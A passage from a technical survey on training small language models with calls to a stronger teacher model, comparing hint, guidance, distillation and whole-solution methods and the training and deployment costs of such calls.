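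A stronger teacher also reduced the number of calls. Qwen3-4B made 0.10 fewer calls per question with Qwen3-235B than with a weaker 70B model. It more often sent the stronger teacher a single combined request, whereas it tended to split a question into several requests for the weaker one. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 38.3% for the 4B learner and from 37.8% to 43.1% for the 8B learner.

Zeng and colleagues then connected the learners trained with Qwen3-235B to a stronger teacher, Qwen3-Max, without further training. Accuracy rose by another three points or so, but the learners asked for help about as often as before, much as the untrained models in You and colleagues' experiments hardly responded to the expert's stated accuracy. A developer could therefore train with a cheaper teacher and use a better one afterwards, at least when the teacher replies with complete answers. Sibyl's learner also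 did better when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced its usual teacher at test time. In RelayLLM, however, where the teacher continues the learner's own text, switching to a larger teacher slightly lowered accuracy.

Developers can directly control how much the learner asks by changing the weight on the penalty for asking. For Qwen3-4B, raising the weight from zero to 0.8 cut the number of calls by 0.43 per question and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so some of the discouraged calls must have been useful. All of these accuracies were measured with the learner able to call the stronger model, and the trade-off between calls and accuracy may differ in other kinds of task. *Learning to Ask* (2026), a later study of how small models acquire information from large ones, points out that the amount of text exchanged matters less for factual questions than for tasks that require long reasoning.

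## Forms of help and how the learner is updated on them

Once the teacher replies, the training system must use the reply to update the learner's weights. It can put a correct solution in the learner's prompt, place it among the rollouts that GRPO compares, or add a separate loss that trains the learner to copy it. Each method trains the learner to write a different piece of text. The choice of method also limits which teachers can be used, because some methods need the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens, and many commercial models return only text.

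| Form of help | What the teacher returns | Text the learner trains on | Is a text-only teacher enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-free hint | Advice on how to proceed | Its own solution, written with the hint in view | Yes |
| Candidate answers in the prompt | A worked solution | Its own solution, written after reading the candidates | Yes |
| Guidance at uncertain tokens | Probabilities for the next token | Text that learner and teacher produce together | No |
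| Whole solution | A worked solution | The teacher's solution | Yes |
| Token-level distillation | A probability for each token the learner wrote | Its own failed attempts | No |

### Learning from text the learner would not have written

GRPO is designed for text that the learner has just written in response to the ordinary task prompt. Researchers call such text on-policy. A solution by the teacher is off-policy, and so is one that the learner wrote with a hint in view, because something other than the unaided learner influenced which tokens appeared. The usual correction multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio

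ρ = π(token) / μ(token),

where π is the probability that the learner gives the token when it sees only the task and the solution so far, and μ is the probability the token had under the process that produced it.

When the learner works alone, ρ starts at 1. Suppose a hint raises the probability of a decisive token from 0.01 to 0.5. If the rollout succeeds, ρ is 0.02, so the token's update is a fiftieth of its usual size, and the learner is slowest to learn the step it was missing. If the rollout fails, GRPO's limit on ρ, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, cancels the token's update.

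A system can instead treat the text as the learner's own and set ρ to 1. The decisive token then has its full weight in the update, but the update becomes a biased estimate of what would improve the learner's unaided attempts.

### Hints without the answer

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8B model that answers questions about images and can write short programs to crop, rotate or measure them. It uses the failure trigger, with eight rollouts per question. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first tries to solve the question itself, and the system discards its attempt if the answer is wrong. Gemini then turns a correct solution into a hint that lists the crucial steps and what each should achieve, without the answer. The learner makes eight more attempts with this hint in the prompt.

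Before the update, the system deletes the hint from the prompt but keeps the solutions the learner wrote with it. This teaches the learner to produce those solutions from the question alone. As Guide did, the system also applies the ratio above, dividing the unhinted probability by the hinted one.

Training with hints modestly raised average accuracy over 13 benchmarks, from 57.75% to 58.98%. Both versions used a reward that favours solving a question without code where possible. Without this reward, hints raised accuracy from 57.10% to 57.62%. Wang and colleagues also ran five benchmarks five times each. On these, adding hints to training with the reward raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, and accuracy with code forbidden fell by 0.7 points. The model had no access to hints in any of these tests.

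One would expect this small effect from the ratio, since the tokens that depend most on the hint get the weakest updates. More revealing hints produce more successes but also more reliance on the hint, which makes this problem worse.

### Candidate answers the learner has to judge

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, let the learner read a full solution but never train it to reproduce the teacher's text. Their method, ZPPO, builds two extra prompts for questions that the learner gets wrong more than half the time:

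- The first shows one correct solution by the teacher and one wrong solution by the learner, in random order and without saying which is which. The teacher shortens both beforehand, keeping the essential steps and the answer.
- The second lists the learner's own wrong answers with the reasoning behind them, and states that they are all wrong.

The learner then generates a new group of rollouts for each prompt. Unlike Beacon, ZPPO keeps the added text in the prompt during the update, so ρ starts at 1 and needs no correction. But this trains the learner on prompts it will never receive in use. ZPPO therefore includes the learner's ordinary rollouts on the plain question in the same update. It also uses a replay buffer to repeat hard questions until the learner solves them unaided at least half the time or newer questions replace them.

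Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about images, with a 27B teacher. Compared with GRPO using the same replay buffer, ZPPO raised the 0.8B learner's average score from 45.5% to 50.3% on image benchmarks, from 28.7% to 33.1% on text benchmarks and from 50.5% to 52.9% on video benchmarks. The 2B learner gained 2.8 points on image benchmarks, 3.0 on text and 1.3 on video. Without the replay buffer, the new prompts did no better on image benchmarks than the buffer did without the prompts.

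There is also direct evidence that the learning carried over to questions shown without candidates. Among replayed questions that the 2B learner had failed on every rollout when they entered the buffer, 28% later reached a success rate of at least half without candidates, compared with 4% under GRPO and replay alone.

The main danger is that the learner copies the candidate it is shown. When the prompt contained only the correct candidate, the 2B learner's success on these prompts started at 88%, but GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, classed 87% of its solutions as copied. This learner ended up below GRPO with replay on all three kinds of benchmark. With two unlabelled candidates, success started at 23%, the judge found copying in 14% of solutions, and the learner finished above GRPO on all three. A high success rate with help can therefore be a sign of copying. The method is also limited by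 the teacher's ability, because there is no correct candidate to show for questions that the teacher fails.

In the same experiments, five earlier hint methods, including Guide, helped mainly on the kind of question used in training. With the 0.8B learner, they scored 0.4 to 1.3 points above GRPO with replay on image benchmarks, but no higher on text and 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on video.

### Guidance at uncertain tokens

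A full solution contains many tokens that the learner could have written anyway. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher a say only where the learner is unsure what to write next. Their method, MENTOR, draws each token of an assisted rollout from a mixture of the two models,

π_mix = (1 − w) π_learner + w π_teacher, with w = min(1, H/γ).

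H is the entropy of the learner's next-token probabilities, and γ is a threshold set from the entropies in the current batch. Suppose H is 60% of γ, the learner gives the right token a probability of 0.05, and the teacher gives it 0.8. The mixture then gives it 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.50. The teacher helps much less when the learner is confidently wrong. If H is 5% of γ, the learner gives the right token 0.005, and the teacher gives it 0.9, the mixture gives it only about 0.05.

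The update treats assisted rollouts generously. An assisted rollout with reward R gets the advantage

A = α × max(0, R − mean reward of the unaided rollouts),

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A failed assisted rollout counts for nothing, which makes sense because the teacher may have caused the failure. A successful one counts fully if the learner failed every time alone, but only a quarter as much if the learner already succeeds 75% of the time. The weight α also declines during training.

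On nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, MENTOR raised a 7B Qwen learner's average score to 46.7%, from 42.8% with GRPO. The average rose from 31.0% to 35.3% for a 3B Qwen learner and from 20.6% to 23.8% for an 8B Llama learner. Prompting the learner with the first half of a teacher's solution raised the 7B Qwen average to 44.1% but lowered Llama's to 19.0%, compared with GRPO. Jiang and colleagues explain that weaker models could not complete the teacher's partial solutions.

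MENTOR has the strictest requirements for the teacher. It needs the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token during the rollout, and the teacher and the learner must share a vocabulary. In practice, the teacher has to be a larger or more specialized model from the same family, running on the developer's own hardware.

### Whole solutions from the teacher

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds complete solutions by a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the learner's group of rollouts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced LUFFY with one teacher solution and seven learner rollouts per task, and calculated the advantages over all eight. If the teacher's solution is correct and all seven rollouts fail, the solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each rollout gets −0.38. The learner therefore gets a training signal even when all its own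 rollouts fail, but the only positive advantage is on text it did not write.

The teacher's token probabilities are often unavailable, and the two models may split text into tokens differently. LUFFY therefore puts 1 in the denominator of the ratio, which leaves only the learner's own probability u. A token with u = 0.01 would then get a fiftieth of the push of one with u = 0.5. To reduce this gap, LUFFY replaces u with the shaped value

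f(u) = u / (u + 0.1),

which, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, gives more weight to unlikely tokens. With this function, the pushes on the two tokens are in proportion to 0.083 and 0.139, a gap of less than two to one.

LUFFY has done poorly in later comparisons. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, it averaged the same as GRPO for the 7B learner and 0.1 points more for the 3B one. The learner also picked up some of the teacher's wording, such as frequent use of "okay" and "wait". Lee and colleagues tested LUFFY and four methods that start the learner from part of a teacher solution, and all five scored below GRPO with replay on text and video benchmarks. Both groups were proposing rival methods, but in both comparisons mixing in whole solutions brought little benefit by itself.

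Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, keep whole solutions but separate the copying from the reinforcement learning. TREK works as follows:

1. The learner attempts each task several times, and the system selects tasks with a very low success rate.
2. The teacher writes several solutions to each selected task, and the system discards the wrong ones.
3. The system measures how unlikely the learner finds each remaining solution, using the average of −log u over its tokens. It leaves out the most and least likely tokens, so that stock phrases or one rare word do not decide the result.
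4. It keeps the solutions closest to what the learner might have written itself.
5. The learner trains briefly on these solutions by ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of every token.
6. GRPO then resumes on the learner's own rollouts.

The short supervised phase is meant to make successful solutions likely enough for the learner to sample, so that GRPO can then reinforce them. It applies no off-policy correction.

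With DeepSeek-V4 as teacher, TREK raised an 8B learner's score on AIME 2025 from 36.9% to 40.3% and a 14B learner's from 39.7% to 44.6%. Averaged over ten training runs, success rose from 75.8% to 82.8% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 12.5% to 26.7% on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. The biggest gain on ALFWorld was on tasks that involve heating an object, where success rose from 59.5% to 78.6%.

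Much of the improvement did not depend on a stronger model. When the learner's own base model wrote the solutions, with notes on its earlier failures in the prompt, the 8B score on AIME 2025 reached 38.5% and ScienceWorld success rose to 23.4%. Xu and colleagues note that plain GRPO can reach about 85% on ALFWorld if it trains for much longer, so on that benchmark the teacher speeds up learning but does not raise the final level.

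### Scoring the learner's failed attempts

In on-policy distillation, as used in DiffGate, each token of the learner's rollout gets the advantage

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_learner(token).

If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the learner gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.1. The importance ratio is not a problem because the text is on-policy, and every token gets its own signal even when every attempt in the group fails.

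On failed attempts, however, most of the advantages this signal produces are negative, especially on tasks where every rollout fails, as Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distill Where You Fail*. The learner finds out which tokens to avoid but sees no correct solution. The teacher also rates continuations of reasoning that may already have gone wrong.

RSTG applies distillation only to groups in which all of the learner's attempts failed, and weights it by the teacher's success rate over eight attempts at the task. It updates only the tokens where the learner is uncertain or the two models disagree strongly. It also adds supervised training on the teacher's shortest correct solution. The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, with a 1.7B learner and a 4B teacher.

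| Training | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.57 |
| GRPO and distillation on all tasks | 50.68 |
| GRPO and distillation on all-failed groups only | 51.37 |
| The same, weighted by the teacher's success rate | 52.69 |
| The same, on selected tokens only | 53.24 |
| The same, with training on correct teacher solutions | 55.39 |

Restricting distillation to failed groups did not by itself beat GRPO. The largest single gain came from the teacher's solutions, which could be supplied as text alone. But when Han and colleagues kept those solutions and removed the weighting and the token selection, the average fell to 51.74%. Distillation was more useful in programming, where adding it to GRPO raised the same learner's average from 60.0% to 64.6%, and the full method reached 67.1%.

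Xu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with supervised training on correct solutions more directly, using the learner's own base model with extra notes as the teacher. Across three sizes of learner, distillation scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower on the AIME tests. When the learner nearly always fails a task, one correct solution seems to help more than detailed criticism of its failed attempts.

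### When the gain in signal outweighs the bias

All of these methods accept some bias in return for a stronger signal. Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, try to calculate when the exchange is worthwhile. They combine two estimates of the best update,

g = (1 − λ) g_own + λ g_guided,

where g_own comes from unaided rollouts, g_guided comes from rollouts with help, and λ is the weight on the help. The first estimate is noisy, with variance σ². The second is biased because help changes what the learner writes. Leaving out a constant, the size of the bias in the combined update is at most

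λ R δ √T,

where R is the largest possible reward, T is the number of tokens in a rollout, and δ measures how far help shifts the distribution of rollouts, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap.

If the two estimates have equal weight, the bound on the total error is (σ² + R²δ²T)/2. This is smaller than the error without help, σ², exactly when R²δ²T is less than σ². Help is therefore useful when the learner's own signal is noisy, the help stays close to what the learner would write, and the solutions are short. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bias term R²δ²T is 1 for a solution of 100 tokens and 10 for one of 1,000. This is a reason to choose solutions near the learner's own, as TREK does, or to leave most tokens to the learner, as MENTOR does.

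The more specific claims by Torres and colleagues are less reliable. They give the best weight on aided rollouts as λ = σ²/(σ² + R²δ²T), but minimizing their own error bound gives half of that. At δ = 0, the aided and unaided estimates are both unbiased and equally noisy, so the best choice is to average them with λ = 0.5, but the published formula gives λ = 1 and ignores the unaided rollouts. They also conclude that help becomes harmful late in training, but that argument uses T for the training step, while their derivation of the bias uses it for the length of a rollout.

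The paper's experiments offer limited support. The weighted method averaged 60.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for GRPO, but the help consisted of stored reasoning patterns, not replies from a stronger model. The paper also reports how much computing time each method needed to reach 50% on AIME 2024, although the highest score it lists on that test is 36.7%.

The theory also fails on the tasks where a teacher is most useful. If the learner never solves a task, its own update is always zero and so has no variance. The formula then sets λ to zero, which means no help. An unbiased update would leave the learner unchanged, so learning anything from such tasks requires some bias.

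### Correct openings that taught almost nothing

Giving the learner the opening of a solution and training it only on the part it adds keeps the teacher's text out of the update. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Survo, a puzzle in which the numbers in a grid have to add up to given totals. The learner, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 0.05% of the hard puzzles before training. After training with openings by a 4B teacher, it solved 0.03% without help. Using only openings from correct solutions raised this to just 0.14%, so the teacher's mistakes were not the main problem.

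The learner had been practising how to finish puzzles from a position it could almost never reach alone. Yang and colleagues then added a loss that trained it to match the teacher's probabilities on the opening itself, and unaided success rose to 59%. A similar run elsewhere in the study reached 46%, still hundreds of times the result without the loss.

In the full method, PIVOT, the learner writes the first 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to 4,096, and the learner finishes the solution. GRPO trains on the whole rollout, and the extra loss applies to the teacher's segment. Success on Survo was 51% when the learner started and 46% when the teacher did. On Minesweeper, the score dropped substantially when the teacher wrote the first 512 tokens instead of the learner. The teacher's text therefore seems easier to learn from when it continues or corrects the learner's own reasoning, which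 applies the principle behind DAgger to language.

For the same total number of teacher tokens, a few long segments also worked better than many short ones. On Survo, two segments of about 4,000 tokens gave 51%, while eight of about 1,000 gave 34%. This seems to conflict with MENTOR's premise that guidance at a few critical tokens is enough, although MENTOR's learners already solved many of their test problems and could continue after a little help.

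The direction of the matching loss also mattered. Forward KL penalizes the learner for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing things the teacher would not, so under reverse KL the learner can settle on one good approach and ignore the others. Reverse KL averaged 35.6% over three logic games, compared with 24.5% for forward KL and 19.5% for the best competing method. On mathematics, the two KL versions scored within about one point of each other. Both use the teacher's probabilities for its 30 most likely tokens at each position, so PIVOT as tested also can't use a teacher that returns only text.

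### Whether the teacher's text belongs in the update

Lee and colleagues argue that the update should not use the teacher's text at all. In their experiments, distillation slightly raised the 0.8B learner's score on image benchmarks but lowered it on text and video, which the training data did not cover. They attribute this to small models memorizing the teacher's answers and losing general ability. Yang and colleagues, however, found that a learner could gain almost nothing unless it trained on the teacher's text.

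The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the two methods that avoid training on teacher text differ in what the learner writes itself. In ZPPO, the learner reads a solution and then writes its own from the beginning, so the update can reinforce any decisive step it adopts. A learner that continues from a supplied opening never writes the steps in that opening. Lee and colleagues also tested this arrangement, and their 0.8B learner scored 27.1% on text benchmarks, below the 28.7% of GRPO with replay. Both studies are consistent with the rule that the learner has to train on text containing the step it was missing. Zhu and Han shortened the opening as the learner improved, which eventually satisfies the same rule.

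It is unclear whether that text should be the teacher's or the learner's own version. The answer probably depends on how much the learner can do at the start, as results for one baseline in the PIVOT study suggest. This baseline, which requires only text from the teacher, trained the learner on 5,000 correct teacher solutions before reinforcement learning. Copying the teacher helped on Survo, where the learner had no approach of its own. The baseline reached 40% there, while GRPO alone stayed at 0.05%. Copying hurt on hard mathematics problems, where a 4B learner started at 5% and already had an approach that reinforcement learning could improve. The baseline reached only 9% on these problems, compared with 21% for GRPO alone.

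The studies also checked for lost abilities on different tasks. Yang and colleagues tested their learners only on the same games and on mathematics, so they could have missed a loss of general ability like the one Lee and colleagues saw after distillation. A better comparison would train learners with both methods on tasks they never solve, such as Survo, and then test them without help on those tasks and on unrelated ones. ZPPO may fail on Survo because a completed grid is easy to copy but hard to reconstruct. Training PIVOT on the teacher's segment as plain text would show whether the token probabilities are necessary, and therefore whether a commercial model could serve as the teacher.

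## What the calls cost

Calls to the teacher during training are a one-off expense for the developer. If the learner still calls the teacher after deployment, those calls add a charge to every task. Published cost figures often cover only the calls made after deployment, even for methods that call the teacher throughout training.

### What belongs in the account

Providers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. *Learning to Ask* counts one output token as six input tokens, in line with commercial prices. Reading can still make up most of the bill. In TRIM, an earlier method in which the teacher rewrites weak steps, every request contains the whole solution so far. In tests in *Learning to Ask*, TRIM's teacher read up to 39 tokens for each one it wrote, so reading accounted for up to 87% of the cost.

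Under the failure trigger, each hint also leads to another group of rollouts, which the learner has to generate. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, price these rollouts by dividing the hourly rent of a GPU by its measured speed. For a 4B model, a rent of $3.49 an hour and a speed of 5,166 tokens a second give a price of about 19 cents per million tokens. Eight extra rollouts of 8,000 tokens each would then cost 1.2 cents, about nine times as much as the longest reply from the most expensive teacher in that study. But with long prompts and a more expensive teacher, the call can easily cost more than the rollouts.

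Failed calls cost as much as successful ones. Nearly half of the calls in Zhang and colleagues' short web tasks failed, so each usable solution cost nearly twice the price of a call.

The cost of waiting for replies is harder to estimate. GRPO cannot compute advantages until every rollout in a group has finished, so one slow reply delays the whole group. Suppose one reply in a hundred takes a minute longer than the rest. In a batch of 64 rollouts with one call each, the chance of at least one such delay is 47%. Leaving eight GPUs idle for that minute would cost almost half a dollar at the rate above, several times the price of 64 long replies. Running other rollouts in the meantime avoids some of this loss.

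### Three ways to impose a budget

A hard cap gives no reward to a rollout that spends more than a fixed amount. A price subtracts some reward for every call or every cent spent. A normalized cost takes a small share off the reward, based on where the rollout's cost falls between the cheapest and the most expensive in its group. The table applies each method to four invented rollouts on the same task.

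| Rollout | Spent on the teacher | Hard cap of 5 cents | Price of 0.05 per cent spent | Normalized cost, at most 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no call | 0 cents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, short reply | 2 cents | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Correct, long reply | 6 cents | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, medium reply | 4 cents | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

If the teacher became ten times as expensive, the cap would reject every rollout with a call, and the price would make even the short reply worthless, but the normalized rewards would not change. Normalizing keeps the penalty in proportion on both easy and hard tasks, but it cannot limit spending to a set amount.

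In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025) used a hard cap to train a 7B model that can call three commercial models. The prompt states whether the budget is low, medium or high, and each level has its own cap, so one trained model can serve all three. The levels controlled cost only loosely, and on MATH500 the medium level cost more than the high one. On AIME 2025, the low level scored 72.5% for $1.98, while sending every question to the strongest teacher, o3, scored 84.2% for $2.05.

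A cap does not reward the learner for reducing costs further once it is under the limit. It also gives a correct answer that exceeds the limit the same reward as a wrong one. In GRPO, if every correct rollout in a group exceeds the cap, all the rollouts earn zero and the group provides no learning signal. The teacher was supposed to prevent such all-zero groups.

A price avoids this cliff, but it sets only how much money a given gain in success is worth. Total spending depends on how often a call is worth its price, so the developer has to try different prices to reach the intended total. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a tiny price, as it can with RelayLLM's penalty.

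### Three depths of help at three prices

Lee and colleagues use a normalized cost in a method called FlyBy. The learner, Qwen3-4B, can pause its reasoning to send a short question to a teacher, and it chooses how strong that teacher should be.

| Depth | Teacher | Longest reply | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 1,000 full-length replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 128 tokens | $0.188 | $0.02 |
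| 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 512 tokens | $0.400 | $0.20 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,536 tokens | $0.870 | $1.34 |

The teacher sees only the question, and the program rejects questions that copy too much of the original problem. Training begins with supervised examples of calls that turned a failing attempt into a successful one. A call qualifies if all four continuations without the reply fail and at least three of four with it succeed. This test includes the control that Sibyl's search for decisive steps lacks. Only 95 of 800 problems yielded an example.

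In the reinforcement learning stage, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − λĈ, with Ĉ = (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min).

C is the cost of the rollout, C_min and C_max are the lowest and highest costs in its group, and λ is 0.1. The cost includes both the learner's and the teacher's tokens, so a short question to the teacher can lower the total if it replaces a long derivation by the learner.

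Lee and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays small beside the reward for a correct answer. If at least one of eight rollouts is wrong, every correct rollout has a positive advantage as long as λ is below 1/7. At λ = 0.2, training can make a correct rollout less likely. For example, if six correct rollouts with no penalty earn 1, a correct rollout with the full penalty earns 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.85, so the rollout that earned 0.8 has a negative advantage. In the experiments, this effect appeared at 0.2 but hardly at all at 0.05 or 0.1.

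The test set consisted of 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge that Qwen3-4B had solved in at most four of 16 attempts. The last column shows the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in eight attempts | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.8% | 21.2% | $1.33 | $27.50 |
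| FlyBy after supervised training | 11.0% | 36.4% | $0.89 | $8.10 |
| FlyBy after reinforcement learning | 16.9% | 46.0% | $0.93 | $5.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% | $2.54 | $11.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6% | 56.9% | $6.26 | $14.30 |

FlyBy was cheaper to run than the same model without a teacher, because the replies replaced some of its own reasoning. It beat Qwen3-14B with eight attempts but not with one. Choosing the depth for each question succeeded nearly as often as always using depth 3 and cost about as much as always using depth 1. Lowering the penalty to 0.05 led the learner to make more of the expensive calls.

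All these figures are for use with the teacher available. The reinforcement learning stage took 80 updates of 64 rollouts each, 5,120 in total. If each rollout cost as much as a test attempt, generating them all would cost about $5, not counting the weight updates or preparing the supervised examples. The teacher can therefore be a minor training expense when it is cheap and the questions are short.

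### Limiting the length of the reply

The method in *Learning to Ask* instead restricts how much the teacher writes. The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can make one call per problem, and a second copy of the same model, trained separately, writes the question. The stated goal is the highest accuracy at which the average cost per problem stays within a budget. Training approaches this goal indirectly, in three stages:

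1. The learner attempts each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds at most 12 times, it earns a reward for asking, and otherwise for not asking.
2. The question writer earns a reward only if a judge model finds the question answerable as it stands, the reply is shorter than a set limit, and the learner's final answer is correct.
3. The learner practises the whole process. Up to the call, its reward depends mainly on whether it should have asked, and after the call only on the answer.

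The first stage makes many calls because it rewards asking about problems the learner already solves three times out of four, so the savings have to come from short replies. With tight limits, the question writer tended to write questions about one specific difficulty. With looser limits, it more often forwarded the whole problem.

After training, the learner called the teacher on about 20% of MATH500 problems and 85% of problems in the much harder AIME. The third stage reduced calls by 35% to 40% on the easiest mathematics problems but by only about 3% on the hardest, with almost no change in accuracy.

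One experiment used programming problems, most of which also required the program to output a planted secret. With replies limited to 2,048 tokens, the learner solved 34.8% of the problems with the teacher's help and 10.0% alone, while the teacher solved 40.4%. The teacher's tokens cost 16% as much as sending it every problem. Across the main benchmarks, the method generally beat systems that choose one model per problem at low and moderate token costs. This advantage was no longer consistent when the comparison counted calls instead of tokens, because the method keeps the cost of each call low but doesn't make calls rare.

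The cost figures leave out any delay and the computation used by the learner and the question writer. Each limit on reply length needs its own question writer, so a developer who changes the limit has to train again.

### Collecting the teacher's help once

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, avoid collecting new help for every budget. In their experiments, a 3B Llama model carries out simulated household tasks, and a separate helper model decides at each step whether a stronger model should take over for that step. They build the helper offline:

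1. They run the training tasks with help at random steps and record where each step leads with and without it. A separate model learns to estimate the chance of success from each situation.
2. They set a price r for a request. A calculation over the recorded steps then finds where help is worthwhile, which is wherever the added chance of success exceeds r times the added number of requests.
3. The same calculation predicts how many requests a task will need. They adjust r until this number fits the budget.
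4. They train the helper to imitate the resulting decisions.

For example, if help raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 and adds 0.8 requests on average, the gain per request is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The helper should ask if the penalty per request is 0.2, but not if it is 0.3. Trying another penalty takes minutes and needs no more calls.

On the harder of two kinds of task, success rose from 30.0% without help to 62.5% with an average of one request per task. Help at every step reached 67.5% with 7.8 requests per task, and random help reached 47.5% with 1.1. There were only 40 test tasks, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The predicted number of requests was close at high prices but too low at the lowest price, where there were 2.2 requests per task instead of the predicted 1.1.

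Min and colleagues state that offline collection greatly reduces calls during training, but the first pass still takes roughly 100 calls per task. It runs each task three times at each of seven rates of random help, from none to every step, for a total of 21 attempts. Each attempt has about ten steps, with help on half of them on average. An online training run with eight rollouts per task and one call in each could go through the tasks about 12 times with the same number of calls. The saving comes from reusing the data for other budgets.

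This reuse works because the household model's weights never change. In a training run that improves the learner, the records of what it does after each step would go out of date.

### Sibyl's accounts

Fang and colleagues report both what Sibyl's 0.6B learner spent on its teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, during training and what it spent in use.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, practice without calls | $10.7 | $13.0 |
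| Stage 2, examples of when to call | $1.7 | $6.5 |
| Stage 3, reinforcement learning with calls | $92.7 | $126.0 |
| Total spent on the teacher in training | $105.1 | $145.5 |
| Tasks in the test set | 140 | 500 |
| Test cost, teacher at every step | $8.6 | $48.5 |
| Test cost, Sibyl | $0.4 | $16.1 |
| GPU hours for training | 149.7 | 205.7 |

On ALFWorld, Sibyl saves 5.9 cents per task, or (8.6 − 0.4)/140 dollars, compared with calling the teacher at every step. Dividing $105.1 by this saving gives a break-even point of about 1,794 tasks. On WebShop, the saving is 6.5 cents per task, or (48.5 − 16.1)/500 dollars, and the break-even point is about 2,245 tasks.

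These break-even points leave out the cost of GPU hours, as Fang and colleagues note. Even at $1 an hour, including that cost would raise the break-even points to about 4,350 and 5,420 tasks. At $3.49 an hour, the rate Lee and colleagues use for a different chip, they would rise to about 10,700 and 13,300. Running the learner also costs money on every task.

The choice of model to compare against matters even more than the missing GPU hours. Few developers would call Qwen3.7-Max at every step on ALFWorld, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same tasks for $5.8 and succeeded on 98.6% of them, compared with 95.2% for Sibyl. Compared with Gemini, Sibyl breaks even after about 2,725 tasks, excluding the cost of GPU hours.

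Sibyl is more usefully compared with a learner trained to work alone. The baseline that imitated the teacher and then trained with GiGPO makes no calls in use. It did as well as Sibyl on WebShop, where Sibyl's calls cost 3.2 cents per task, so Sibyl's extra spending there would not be recovered over any number of tasks. On ALFWorld, Sibyl's calls cost 0.3 cents per task and its success rate was 3.5 points higher than the baseline's, or about 8 cents for each additional success.

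The breakdown by stage supports the same conclusion. On ALFWorld, the first $10.7 paid for nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining $94.4 added only 4.3 points. The running cost also depends heavily on the learner. On the WebShop test set, it was $1.1 for the 1.7B version instead of $16.1.

### Measured prices after deployment

Sibyl's calls cost less than a cent each because the teacher returns a single action. Advice on longer work is more expensive. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) measured the cost of consultation after deployment, with both models' weights fixed. The smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, could consult Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task. The system used a small lookup table of learned values to decide when to ask, based on signs such as recent errors and progress on the task. The table below shows success rates and the total cost for each test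 set.

| Benchmark | Smaller model alone | With consultation | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 software repairs | 18.0%, $11.48 | 48.0%, $22.09 | 62.0%, $45.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 50 command-line tasks | 21.3%, $9.76 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 51.3%, $60.99 |
| τ²-bench, 40 customer-service tasks | 72.5%, $5.07 | 93.3%, $7.77 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

On SWE-bench, each call to the stronger model added about 8 cents, including any change in the cost of the smaller model's own work. Each additional solved task cost 71 cents, compared with $1.56 when the stronger model did everything. With nearly as many calls made at random times, the smaller model solved only 28.0% of the tasks. A competing method that tries the smaller model first and hands doubtful answers to the stronger one cost $59.68, more than using the stronger model from the start, because it often ran both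 models.

The controller's reward subtracts a penalty for each consultation. Raising this penalty to five times its usual level reduced consultations from 2.8 to 1.6 per task and the total cost from $22.09 to $16.63, but success fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. Sowietzki and colleagues calculated the new policy by reusing the original training attempts, much as Min and colleagues do with theirs. Some of the money was wasted because the smaller model ignored advice it had received, which was the main fault in 58% of the remaining failures on SWE-bench.

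### Contract limits

A developer who trains on a commercial model's replies must also consider the provider's terms. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that training on a stronger model's outputs is common and not itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competitors. The restriction applies most directly to methods that teach the learner to copy whole solutions, though hints are outputs too. Whether a small model that fills in web forms competes with a general assistant depends on the exact wording of the terms and on what the developer does with the model. An open-weight teacher avoids the question if its licence allows training on its outputs, and it can also supply the token probabilities that several of the training methods need.

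## How a learner comes to depend on help

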